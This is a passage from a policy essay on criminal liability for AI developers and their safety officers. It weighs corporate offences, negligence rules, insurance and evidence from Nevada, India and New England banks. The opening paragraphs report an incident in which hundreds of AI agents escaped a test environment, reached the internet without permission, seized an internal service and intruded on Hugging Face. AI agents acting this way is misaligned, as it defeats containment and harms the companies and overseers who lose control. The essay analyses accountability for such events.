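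The precedents do not require that, however. Carlos Abarca did not intend TSB's computers to fail, and John Park did not bring the rats into the warehouse. Abarca's case was about what he had checked, and Park's was about what he had the power to correct. The hypothetical officer would likewise answer for the restart, because it was a human decision that somebody could have made differently.

Foreseeability depends on how precisely one describes the danger. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called the incident "absolutely wild" on her blog Planned Obsolescence, and parts of it surprised her. An officer could not fairly be expected to predict that 700 agents would cooperate against a particular company. But OpenAI's first security hire, Ariel Herbert-Voss, told KQED that she had worked there on almost exactly this risk, that of models good enough to cheat their way through the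 infrastructure around them. By July 7, OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission and taken over an internal service, so an officer who knew those facts could have foreseen another escape.

The problem of "many hands" is a bigger obstacle to personal liability than the agents' independence. One team saw the warning signs in May, other staff gave the advice in June, a third group led the July response, and researchers launched the new runs. Each could have acted reasonably on what they knew. If an officer were made legally responsible after the event, that officer would be a scapegoat. It would be much fairer to require the developer to name in advance the person who must approve a restart after a containment failure, and to make sure that person receives every earlier warning.

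### Slabe's corporate offence

*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes charging the company, which would avoid the search for a responsible individual. Darryl Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, bases the proposal on a British offence that punishes large organisations for failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by law and that the defendant had developed and deployed it, but not that the system or anyone at the company had a guilty mind. Deployment would include internal use, so the offence would cover tests like ExploitGym.

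The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Parliament dropped a similar reversal of the burden of proof for individual bankers, but it is easier to justify for a company, which holds the test logs and cannot go to prison.

Slabe considers two alternatives. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would treat an AI system somewhat like an employee, so that its conduct counts as the company's. Slabe objects that this would ignore how good the company's safeguards were and leave courts to infer a state of mind from the system's behaviour. Gabriel Weil would make developers pay for damage however careful they had been. Slabe has some sympathy with this, especially where the aim is compensation, but objects that damages only move money between two parties and do not mark the conduct as wrong.

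The offence suits the facts of the July attack better than most forms of personal liability do. A court could consider the May warnings, the June advice and the missing monitors together, without deciding which employee should have connected them. OpenAI would argue that it had tested the isolated environment and that the agents used unknown flaws. Prosecutors would answer that the company had left an effective monitoring tool switched off.

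The threshold could easily defeat such a case, though. Slabe gives no figure, and a legislature that copied the billion-dollar damage figure in California's definition of catastrophic risk would exclude the Hugging Face intrusion. The proposal also contains no duty to report. A company that disclosed an incident early would give prosecutors the first element of the offence, much as the officer does under *Park*. Congress could reduce the resulting incentive to stay quiet by counting prompt disclosure towards the due-diligence defence.

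Shareholders would still pay the fine. Slabe expects a conviction to damage the careers of the company's officers too, but that depends on whether the board holds anyone responsible. A narrow personal duty could work alongside the corporate offence. The company would be liable for the harm, and the officer who approved a restart would be liable only if they had failed to read the warnings or turn the monitors on.

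## What personal liability does to diligence, candour and recruitment

If a company already pays for the harm it causes, legislators need a separate reason to punish one of its employees as well. One reason economists have offered is that an employee may have too little to lose when the company can only dismiss them. Economic models also predict that badly designed penalties will push people towards silence, or towards work that an investigator can count. Studies of directors and bankers support parts of both predictions. Where personal liability fell, companies corrected more accounting errors and banks took more risks. When India increased it, many expert directors resigned.

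### When dismissal is not enough

*Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) assumes that a company must pay for all the harm it causes. The company will want its employees to be careful, but it can usually punish carelessness only by withholding pay, dismissing them or suing for whatever assets it can find. If an accident would cost far more than employees stand to lose, they will take too little care. The state can threaten them with heavier penalties, because people who face prison for not paying a fine will use their savings and borrow from relatives to pay it.

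In their example, an accident costs $500,000. The chance of one is 4% if an employee is careless and 1% if the employee takes care, which costs $2,000 in effort. Care is worthwhile because it reduces the expected harm by $15,000. If the company pays no wage after an accident, it must offer about $32,300 to attract a careful worker, who can then expect $30,000 after the cost of care. A careless worker can expect about $31,000 from the same wage, so the worker is better off being careless.

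With a $100,000 fine, the company has to raise the wage to about $33,300 to make up for the risk. A careful worker still ends up with $30,000, but a careless one can now expect only $28,000.

The company also gains, because its expected cost per worker, including payments for accidents, falls from $50,000 to $38,000, or to $37,000 if the state subtracts the worker's fine from what the company owes. By this reasoning, AI developers should welcome personal fines, yet Anthropic asked California to drop the perjury clause from SB 1047. Perhaps the executives who decide what a company lobbies for are thinking of their own liability. They may also expect courts to make mistakes, a possibility the example leaves out.

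Polinsky and Shavell recommend that the company pay regardless of fault but that the state punish employees only for negligence. An employee who meets the standard of care then pays nothing, which is a much stronger reason to take care than under strict liability, where more care only makes a fine a little less likely. A negligence rule also lets the state threaten prison without imprisoning anyone who meets the standard. This reasoning favours Britain's reasonable-steps rule over the food and drug doctrine in *Park*.

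The advantage shrinks if courts often get the standard wrong. Employees who fear a mistaken finding of negligence may take excessive precautions or avoid useful work. This is a real danger in AI because experts still disagree about what adequate testing looks like. A nervous safety officer might forbid tests with safeguards turned off, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, even when well-isolated tests would reveal a dangerous ability before release.

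Unlike the company in the model, a frontier developer could cause a catastrophe that costs more than the developer is worth, and California's maximum penalty is only $1 million per violation. The developer may therefore have too little reason to pay for safety. Fining the safety officer does not give that officer a bigger budget. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a company with some chance of escaping liability should pay more than the harm when it is caught. If it has one chance in four of being caught, for example, it should pay four times the harm. Legislators who think developers spend too little on safety should therefore start with the corporate penalty.

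The workers in the model also decide for themselves how careful to be, unlike a safety officer who needs the chief executive's permission to delay a release. A larger fine cannot make that officer take precautions they have no power to take.

### Work that an investigator can count

Schools that pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores may raise the scores but make pupils less curious. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) use this example in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* to explain why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they can measure part of an employee's output. Because an employee's attention is limited, a reward for one task draws attention away from the others. The harder those other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward should be. They also mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a statewide test.

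The argument applies equally to penalties. An investigator can easily check whether a safety officer kept minutes, collected signatures and filed reports on time, but it is much harder to check whether the officer thought seriously about dangers that nobody had listed. If officers can lose their careers over a missing form but not over a lack of imagination, they will put the forms first. Even a sincere officer can behave this way, because time before a release is limited.

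Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to somebody else. At an AI developer, one manager could face penalties if a required test was not run on the released version of a model, while researchers who look for unfamiliar dangers would face none for missing one. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also implies that each task should belong to just one person, which supports the British practice of giving every key responsibility to a named manager.

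An employer can also get more effort on a hard-to-measure task by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. A developer that stopped tying its safety officer's bonus to release dates would make safety work relatively more attractive without threatening anyone. Share options are harder to deal with, especially for an officer who co-founded the company, because the options' value may depend on releasing models quickly.

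### The cost of writing down a concern

The figures in this example are invented. A safety officer suspects a gap in a model's safeguards. If the officer says nothing, there is a 2% chance of serious harm. If that harm occurs, there is a 10% chance that a court punishes the officer, because there is little evidence that the officer knew. If the officer records the concern in a memo, colleagues fix part of the problem and the chance of harm falls to 1%. But the memo proves what the officer knew, so the chance of punishment after harm rises to 60%.

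The expected sanction, as a share of the penalty, is the chance of harm multiplied by the chance of punishment. The last column assumes a penalty as bad for the officer as losing $1 million.

| What the officer does | Chance of harm | Chance of sanction after harm | Expected sanction | With a $1 million penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 2% | 10% | 0.2% | $2,000 |
| Records the concern | 1% | 60% | 0.6% | $6,000 |
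| Records it, with a good-faith escalation defence | 1% | 5% | 0.05% | $500 |
| Sends a useless memo, with the same defence | 2% | 5% | 0.1% | $1,000 |

By writing the memo, the officer has halved the danger but tripled their own risk. If the harm would cost the public $500 million, the memo prevents $5 million in expected damage but costs the officer $4,000. Many officers would write it anyway out of concern for the victims or the company, but a law that relies on that concern to outweigh the personal risk works against its own purpose.

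Raising the penalty to $10 million does not help, because the officer's expected cost becomes $20,000 for silence and $60,000 for candour, a gap ten times as wide. The incentive to speak up depends on how the chance of punishment differs between officers who do and officers who don't. With these figures, recording the concern is safer for the officer only if the chance of punishment after harm falls below 20%.

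A good-faith escalation defence protects an officer who promptly reported the problem to someone able to fix it. If it reduces the 60% to 5%, the candid officer's expected sanction falls to 0.05% of the penalty, a quarter of the silent officer's. Legislators could also increase the risk of staying silent through a negligence rule that lets courts punish officers who should have known about the gap. If this raised the 10% to more than 30%, the silent officer would be worse off than the candid one even without a defence. The defence seems preferable because it doesn't require regulators to win difficult cases about what someone failed to notice.

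The last row of the table shows how the defence could itself produce defensive paperwork. An officer who sends a vague warning that changes nothing leaves the chance of harm at 2% but still halves their personal risk. Officers would have a reason to send such memos about everything, and executives would soon stop reading them. The law should therefore protect officers only when they warn someone with the power to act about a specific problem and ask for a decision.

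Penalties on companies can also discourage people from looking for misconduct. Hamdani and Klement show that very harsh sanctions against a whole professional firm might reduce monitoring within it. Slabe's proposed corporate offence for AI developers could have the same effect if the fines were very large.

### After Nevada protected its officers

In 2001 Nevada changed its default rule on when directors and officers of companies incorporated there are liable for breaching their duties to the company. Under the new rule they were liable only if the breach involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Litigation Risk and Debt Contracting* (2021). The change applied to every Nevada company at once, without a shareholder vote, so researchers could compare those companies with others before and after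 it.

Donelson and Yust (2014) made that comparison in *Litigation Risk and Agency Costs* and found that Nevada companies lost value, performed worse and had to correct more accounting errors. The loss of value was greatest where investors had the least protection. Boards also tied chief executives' pay less closely to results.

The accounting errors are the most useful result for judging diligence. Supporters of a negligence rule would expect mistakes to rise when the law excuses carelessness. However, this law also removed liability for many breaches of the duty of loyalty, which requires managers to put the company's interests before their own, so some of the harm may have come from self-serving managers.

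Eldar (2017), in *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value*, disputes the fall in value, arguing that the earlier study used limited data and misread the law's effect on Nevada companies. His own sample of 106 companies showed no drop in share prices when the law passed. He also found that small companies that chose Nevada tended to have higher market values relative to their assets, perhaps because they saved money on lawsuits. He thinks accounting corrections may be more frequent simply because fragile companies like to incorporate in Nevada.

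That explanation works better for a simple comparison between states than for a rise in errors after the law changed. Share prices in 2001 also reflected investors' expectations, and investors may not have foreseen that managers would become more careless. But Eldar's doubts about the value estimates are reasonable, and neither study separates officers from directors. It is safest to treat Nevada as moderate evidence that personal liability reduces mistakes, and weak evidence about its net value to shareholders.

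The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Nevada v. Delaware* (2026) reports that Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, now also lets companies opt in to Nevada's protection.

### Disclosure rises in some studies and falls in others

In 1999 a federal appeals court made it harder for shareholders in nine western states to sue over misleading statements. Plaintiffs there had to show facts strongly suggesting that executives were "deliberately reckless", while ordinary recklessness was enough elsewhere. The American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019) describes a study by Joel Houston and colleagues, who matched 467 companies in those states with the same number of similar companies elsewhere.

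Before the ruling, companies in the western states and the other companies published profit forecasts about equally often. Three years after it, the western companies averaged 2.5 forecasts a year and the others 3.5. When the Supreme Court made the standard more uniform in 2007, the western companies became more likely to publish forecasts again. This reversal makes it less likely that a regional trend, such as the collapse of technology shares, explains the whole result. Nevada companies also published fewer forecasts after the 2001 law.

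Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure*, found that companies disclosed more after state laws made it harder for shareholders to bring derivative lawsuits, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors or officers. The companies published more forecasts and more voluntary announcements, and wrote longer discussions of their results.

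Both findings can be right. Houston and colleagues note that people may say less if they fear lawsuits over misstatements and more if they fear lawsuits over withheld information. The effect of liability on candour therefore depends on whether people are also liable for what they leave out. A law that punished a safety officer for an inaccurate risk report but not for omitting a known danger would encourage short, vague reports.

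Length is a poor measure of candour. *Shareholder Litigation Risk and Readability of Corporate Financial Disclosures* (Ganguly, Ganguly and colleagues, 2021) uses changes in the law to show that a greater risk of lawsuits makes companies' financial reports harder to read. Critics of personal liability expect this sort of defensive writing from AI developers.

However, *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2007) found that companies at greater risk of lawsuits also published more readable warnings about their forecasts and updated them more from year to year. The most likely reason is a "safe harbor" in US securities law, which protects a company from liability for a forecast that turns out wrong if "meaningful" cautionary language accompanies it. A clear, current warning could therefore help the company in court. The study compares companies that may differ in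 other ways, so it is weaker evidence than a study of a change in the law would be. It still suggests that lawyers will write plainly when legal protection depends on it.

These studies concern financial statements, and most of the lawsuits threatened the company as well as its officers. A profit forecast is also easier to check than a claim that a model is safe. An AI law could make safety claims easier to check by requiring test results and incident dates, which investigators can compare with the developer's records.

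### India's departing directors

India provides the clearest evidence about recruitment. Under the Companies Act of 2013, an independent director, who sits on the board but does not run the company, can be liable for corporate wrongdoing if they knew about it and consented to it, or if they "had not acted diligently". The liability began in April 2014, and companies had a year to comply with the act. Courts applied the rule strictly and froze the personal assets of some directors.

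Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen (2021), in *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors*, studied companies on India's National Stock Exchange. The share of independent directors leaving each year rose from 10.2% to 13.9% when the new liability rule took effect, then fell to 8.6%. Resignations accounted for the increase. Executives on the same boards, whom the rule did not affect, were not significantly more likely to leave. Independent directors who gave up all their board seats were less likely than earlier leavers to join another board the next year.

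Both good and bad directors left. Those with doctorates became 6.7 percentage points more likely to leave, and those with degrees in accounting, finance or law also left more often. Directors who had missed at least a quarter of the previous year's meetings were 5.8 points more likely to leave. Attendance improved among those who stayed, although fees for attending rose at the same time and directors were expected under the act to try to attend every meeting.

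Directors were most likely to leave companies that had a history of breaking listing rules, were in industries with a reputation for corruption, or were difficult for an outsider to monitor. They also left boards that paid them less. So dangerous companies had the most trouble keeping knowledgeable directors, even though such directors might do the most good there.

Share prices fell by 0.59% around the act's passage, which suggests investors disliked the change, though other news at the time could have contributed. When companies replaced an independent director after the reform, the change in their value was 1.16 percentage points worse than for similar replacements before it, but this difference is only weakly statistically significant. New directors were about as qualified as earlier recruits, so the difference may reflect what the departures revealed about the companies rather than a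 shortage of talent.

In the same period, India also began to require at least one woman on each board, limited how many boards a person could join and banned share options for independent directors. Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen excluded the directors and companies most affected by these changes and still found more departures. They also found no sign that busier directors were leaving because of extra work. These results make personal liability the most likely main cause, although the study cannot rule out every alternative.

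An AI safety officer works full time and can inspect the models, so they should be less afraid than an Indian director of being blamed for problems they couldn't see. But the officer has a whole career at stake rather than a part-time seat, and modern AI models are hard to understand even for someone who can inspect them.

AI developers are also freer to pay officers for the risk than Indian companies were, because India capped directors' pay. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, the employer raises the wage by $1,000 to cover a 1% chance of a $100,000 fine. OpenAI already offered its head of preparedness a high salary, though the job carried no special personal penalty. An officer who could go to prison might want much more, and some people would refuse whatever the salary.

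### Can a tougher rule attract better people?

In one American case, greater legal risk seems to have brought in more qualified directors. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Litigation Risk and the Independent Director Labor Market* (2019) reports that companies added independent members to their pay committees after the *Investors Bancorp* decision increased the risk of lawsuits over pay at companies incorporated in Delaware. The new members had more degrees and certificates or wider professional networks. Companies may have wanted experts for protection, or people without expertise may have become unwilling to serve.

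But protection from lawsuits can also attract talent. *Director Liability Protection and the Quality of Independent Directors* reports that companies in the western states recruited better independent directors after the 1999 ruling there, though only from some groups of candidates. Companies that moved to Nevada made the same argument to their shareholders, though managers have an obvious interest in arguing for limits on their own liability. Eldar quotes one company that wanted to "attract and retain qualified directors who otherwise might be unwilling to serve".

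Which effect is stronger probably depends on the details of the job. The Delaware decision concerned one task, setting pay, and a competent person could tell what the courts wanted. India's law exposed outsiders to liability for misconduct anywhere in the company. A narrow duty to check specified tests would be closer to the Delaware case, and a general duty to prevent AI catastrophes would be closer to the Indian one.

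Surveys of security chiefs and compliance officers are a less reliable guide than actual resignations. Companies that sell security products or compliance services pay for many of these surveys, and professional associations run others. Both gain when the job sounds frightening. Respondents lose nothing by threatening to resign or to turn down any job without insurance. The British regulator's survey of the firms it supervises may have the opposite bias.

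A better survey would ask officers whether, after a peer at another company was charged, they had actually left a job, won a pay rise, or stopped putting a type of warning in writing. It would also need answers from before the charges, because officers leave for other reasons too, as the turnover at OpenAI shows.

### Bankers who married at the right time

New England's bankers in the 1860s and 1870s could lose their own property if their banks failed. A husband traditionally controlled his wife's property, and his creditors could take much of it. States then passed laws that protected a married woman's property from her husband's debts. A banker who married after such a law therefore had less of the household's wealth at risk than one who married before it.

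Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, compared the banks these men ran between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after the law took effect borrowed more, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and took longer to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression that began in 1873. The differences were largest where the law had protected the most wealth.

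The managers with more to lose reported losses sooner, although many critics expect liability to make people hide bad news. A likely explanation is that a banker who will share in the final loss wants to stop it growing, whereas one who fears being punished for reporting it wants to delay.

The comparison has limits. Cautious men may have married earlier, or chosen different wives once the laws changed, although this is less likely to explain the whole effect because it was stronger among those with more protected wealth. These bankers also ran their banks, whereas many safety officers only advise. The closest equivalent for AI is probably deferred pay, as in British banking. A developer should cancel fewer of an executive's deferred shares when the executive reports a safety failure promptly, to avoid recreating the incentive to hide problems.

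### What insurance leaves behind

Almost every large American company insures its directors and officers, and most also promise to indemnify them. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found that outside directors had rarely paid anything out of their own pockets for failing to do their jobs, even in the United States.

*Director Liability Protection, Earnings Management, and Audit Pricing (2015)* reports that liability laws still matter when insurance removes most of the financial risk, perhaps because directors want to avoid the time and trouble of a lawsuit. Reputation matters as well. *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors* covers 409 companies that corrected their accounts between 1997 and 2001. Courts and the SEC imposed few penalties on their directors, but at companies that had to lower their reported profits, 48% of directors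 left within three years, compared with 33% at companies with similar performance.

Polinsky and Shavell would let employees insure themselves, provided that the employee and the company together pay for the full harm. The buyer then weighs the benefit of lower financial risk against the cost of extra accidents. That condition fails for catastrophic AI risks, because no developer could pay for the worst outcomes. The public would bear much of the cost if generous insurance made an officer careless.

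Insurance does not remove the bias against candour either. Suppose a policy pays 90% of the $1 million penalty in the earlier illustration. The officer's expected cost is then $200 for staying silent and $600 for putting a concern in writing. These smaller amounts give the officer less reason to be careful and less reason to hide things, but candour still costs three times as much as silence.

Paying for an officer's defence, as the Wells Fargo insurance did for David Julian, lets the officer make the regulator prove its case. This reduces the legal errors that lead innocent people to practise defensively. Paying the fine mainly reduces the punishment of officers who lost their cases.

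A sensible arrangement would therefore cover an honest officer's legal costs but leave the officer to pay at least part of any fine for negligence, perhaps up to a fixed share of annual pay, so that the fine hurts but does not ruin the officer. Insurers could also charge less when a developer gives its officer direct access to the board, or ask for evidence that the company answers safety warnings. They would have to consider more than the number of warnings, because rewarding numbers alone would encourage the useless memos in the illustration.

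Independent directors in India had few of these protections. The act barred companies from indemnifying them for wrongdoing, the insurance market was small, and the available policies typically did not cover criminal or regulatory penalties. The number of Indian resignations is therefore probably near the upper end of what a similar rule would cause at a well-insured American company.

### The precedents side by side

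The table covers the main precedents for punishing an AI safety officer. In the last column, "not measured" means no study seems to have compared similar companies with and without the rule.

| Precedent | Trigger | Fault standard | Authority required | Sanctions imposed | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British senior managers regime | The firm breaks a rule in the manager's area | Negligence | Responsibility for that area | Few; Carlos Abarca paid £81,620 | Managers report clearer responsibilities; misconduct not measured |
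| US fraud and obstruction law for security chiefs | A misleading statement, or hiding facts from an investigation | Intent or recklessness for most fraud; intent for obstruction | None | Joseph Sullivan: probation and a $50,000 fine; Timothy Brown: none | Security chiefs fear candid memos; not measured |
| US anti-money-laundering law | The company lacks an effective programme | Wilfulness, which includes recklessness in civil cases | Judged case by case; Thomas Haider could close outlets | Haider: $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work | Not measured |
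| US bank supervision | Failure to challenge, test or report misconduct | Contested; the cases settled before a court ruled | Contested | Two Wells Fargo auditors paid $150,000 in total; the risk officer paid nothing | Long disputes; not measured |
| Signed accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley | An untrue certificate | Knowledge for the crime; possibly carelessness in civil cases | The post of chief executive or finance chief | Rare for the signature alone | More internal signatures; mixed evidence on honesty |
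| US food and drug law | A banned product or condition | None in the offence, though prison may require negligence | Power to prevent or correct it | John Park: $50 per count; the DeCosters: three months in prison | Not measured |
| UK Online Safety Act | The company withholds or falsifies information | Failure to take all reasonable steps | A senior role in compliance | No known cases | Too early to measure |

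No regulator has imposed many of these penalties, so it is hard to know whether a stricter version would work. The better evidence comes from Nevada, India and New England, where a law changed many people's risk of personal liability at about the same time, though none of those laws concerned safety officers.

Liability seems most likely to improve disclosure when it covers withholding information as well as misstating it, and when prompt reporting reduces the officer's risk. The fall in profit forecasts after the 1999 ruling fits the idea that a threat of lawsuits can encourage openness, and the clearer warnings under the American safe harbor suggest that protection can too. Joseph Sullivan of Uber would have gained no such protection by reporting the breach.

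Personal liability appears to make people more diligent only if they can act on the risks they are liable for. The New England bankers could decline a risky loan, and Nevada's executives could check their accounts. Indian directors had less control and less information, and many responded by leaving. A safety officer with no say over releases would face the same choice between accepting the liability and leaving.

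Defensive paperwork is more likely when the law rewards a document whether or not it changed anything, as with many of the internal signatures that companies collect under Sarbanes-Oxley. Unclear standards make this worse, because an officer who can't tell what a court will consider reasonable has good reason to record everything. A rule that treats a warning as proof of guilt also makes it worse, though it may instead lead the officer to keep no record at all.
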